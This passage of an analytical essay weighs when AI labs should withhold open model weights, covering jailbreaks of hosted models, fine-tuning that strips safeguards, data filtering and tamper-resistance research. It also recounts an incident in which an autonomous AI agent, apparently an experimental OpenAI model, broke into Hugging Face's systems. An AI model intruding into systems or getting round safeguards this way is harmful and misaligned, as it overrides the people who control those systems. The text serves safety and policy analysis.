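But those scores leave out the American models' safeguards, which the institutes had switched off. Safeguards on hosted models do fail. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI used hundreds of universal jailbreaks to get past the protections of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch their models when this happens, but Moonshot can't cut off an attacker who runs his own copy of Kimi K3. Publishing the weights therefore adds the danger that comes from nobody being able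 to monitor and interrupt the use of an ability. This is less than the ability's full danger, but it can still be large.

One lab's restraint may also achieve little if its competitors publish similar models. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. The same applies within China, where DeepSeek might publish a model similar to one Moonshot had withheld.

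How much this matters depends on how soon the competitor releases its model. Suppose in the example that a competitor releases an equivalent model some time after the first lab's decision, and that it is dangerous whenever the first one is. If 5% of models are dangerous, each month before the competitor's release prevents 3 in expected harm and loses 1.25 in benefits. The first lab's half-month of testing, a loss of 5, is worthwhile if the competitor needs about three months or more. Withholding by one lab on its own can thus be worthwhile, but the benefit does not last long if competitors are close behind.

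A condition that several labs adopted together would last until the first lab outside the agreement caught up. A government could also impose a condition on all its labs at once. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that as open models come to pose cyber and biological risks close to those of Mythos, China may find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Labs that had already tested a condition of their own could then offer it to the regulator, which might otherwise write a much blunter rule.

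### Open models as a defence

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the platform where Zhipu and many other labs publish their weights, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands.

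The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. No attacker data or stolen credentials left their network. Hall reports that the intruder was an experimental OpenAI model, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent every serious accident.

This was a benefit of open weights. A hosted model with fewer refusals for verified investigators would have solved only part of the problem, because the company would still have had to send its credentials to someone else's servers. Any condition for withholding weights has to take the loss of such uses into account. In the example with 5% of models dangerous, withholding is no longer worthwhile once openness is worth more than 18 a month instead of 10.

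But the staff used GLM-5.2 to read logs and reconstruct events, which didn't require the best available model for carrying out attacks. A rule against publishing models that solve more than half of CAISI's difficult hacking puzzles would have allowed the release of GLM-5.2, at least in the form Zhipu published. The case is a good argument against a very low threshold but provides little evidence about models far above it. Hugging Face adds that the episode isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before they need it.

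Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch, according to The Next Web, that this is overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about most organisations. Hugging Face has AI engineers and the hardware to run a very large model at short notice, while a hospital may struggle to install ordinary software updates on time. A lab could give vetted security teams the weights of a flagged model without publishing them, though every additional copy makes a leak more likely.

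### Removing the ability before release

A developer wouldn't need to withhold a model if it could reliably remove the dangerous ability before release. Moonshot and Tencent tried to remove hacking ability in 2026. Whether removal can replace a withholding condition depends on how much work it takes to restore the ability.

Training a model to refuse gives little protection. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences against tampering. For every model, they found at least one modification that made it comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. This also happens outside laboratories. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

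Developers should also be careful about trusting their own tests of a defence. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which inventors often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best defences lasted several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Tse and colleagues add that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without intact safeguards grows as models get larger.

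Filtering the training data has given better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without documents related to dual-use biology. The strongest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). This was more than ten times better than the safeguards the researchers added after training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), strict filtering has proven the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but robustly safeguarding open-weight models remains unsolved.

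O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Good training data may be harder to get, since even the harmless stand-in material and tests that researchers in this field use cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on part of the result. It re-examines one filtered and one unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. A model's weights can be rewritten so that its answers stay the same but it learns at a different speed. After a rewrite of this kind, which took little compute, the filtered model learned the missing material about as fast as the unfiltered one. When the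 unfiltered model was slowed down, the filtered one could even learn faster. A developer therefore can't infer from the missing data alone that the ability will be slow to return. These runs were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original experiment, so they don't show that filtering is useless.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by repeatedly pushing the model away from a subject during training, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. With the largest model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. The absolute increase is less impressive, from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model, but the largest had only about one billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has roughly 750 billion.

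Most of this evidence concerns biology and medicine, where a model needs specific facts. Hacking is harder to separate because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, and Casper and colleagues list it among the abilities for which it is still unclear how useful filtering is. Moonshot's trimmed model could still do most of the exploitation tasks in the company's own test.

Removing dangerous material makes a model less risky, but to find out how much, the developer has to retrain the modified model as an attacker would and measure how much of the dangerous capability returns. If too much returns, the developer must again decide whether to publish, and it still needs a condition for withholding the weights.

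### Rules that companies withdraw

Companies can withdraw written rules too. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026, and Meta removed "Do not release" from its framework two months later. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that such rules last only until they become burdensome. Even a brief lapse matters for weights, because a company could publish a dangerous model during it, and restoring the rule afterwards wouldn't bring the weights back.

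Anthropic at least withdrew its pledge publicly, so anyone who had relied on it could see that it no longer held. A lab can drop a private rule without outsiders noticing.

A company could also make its rule harder to abandon quickly by promising that changes take effect only after ninety days and never apply to a model it has already tested. It could still break that promise, but it couldn't loosen the rule the week a model crossed the threshold and then claim to have followed it.
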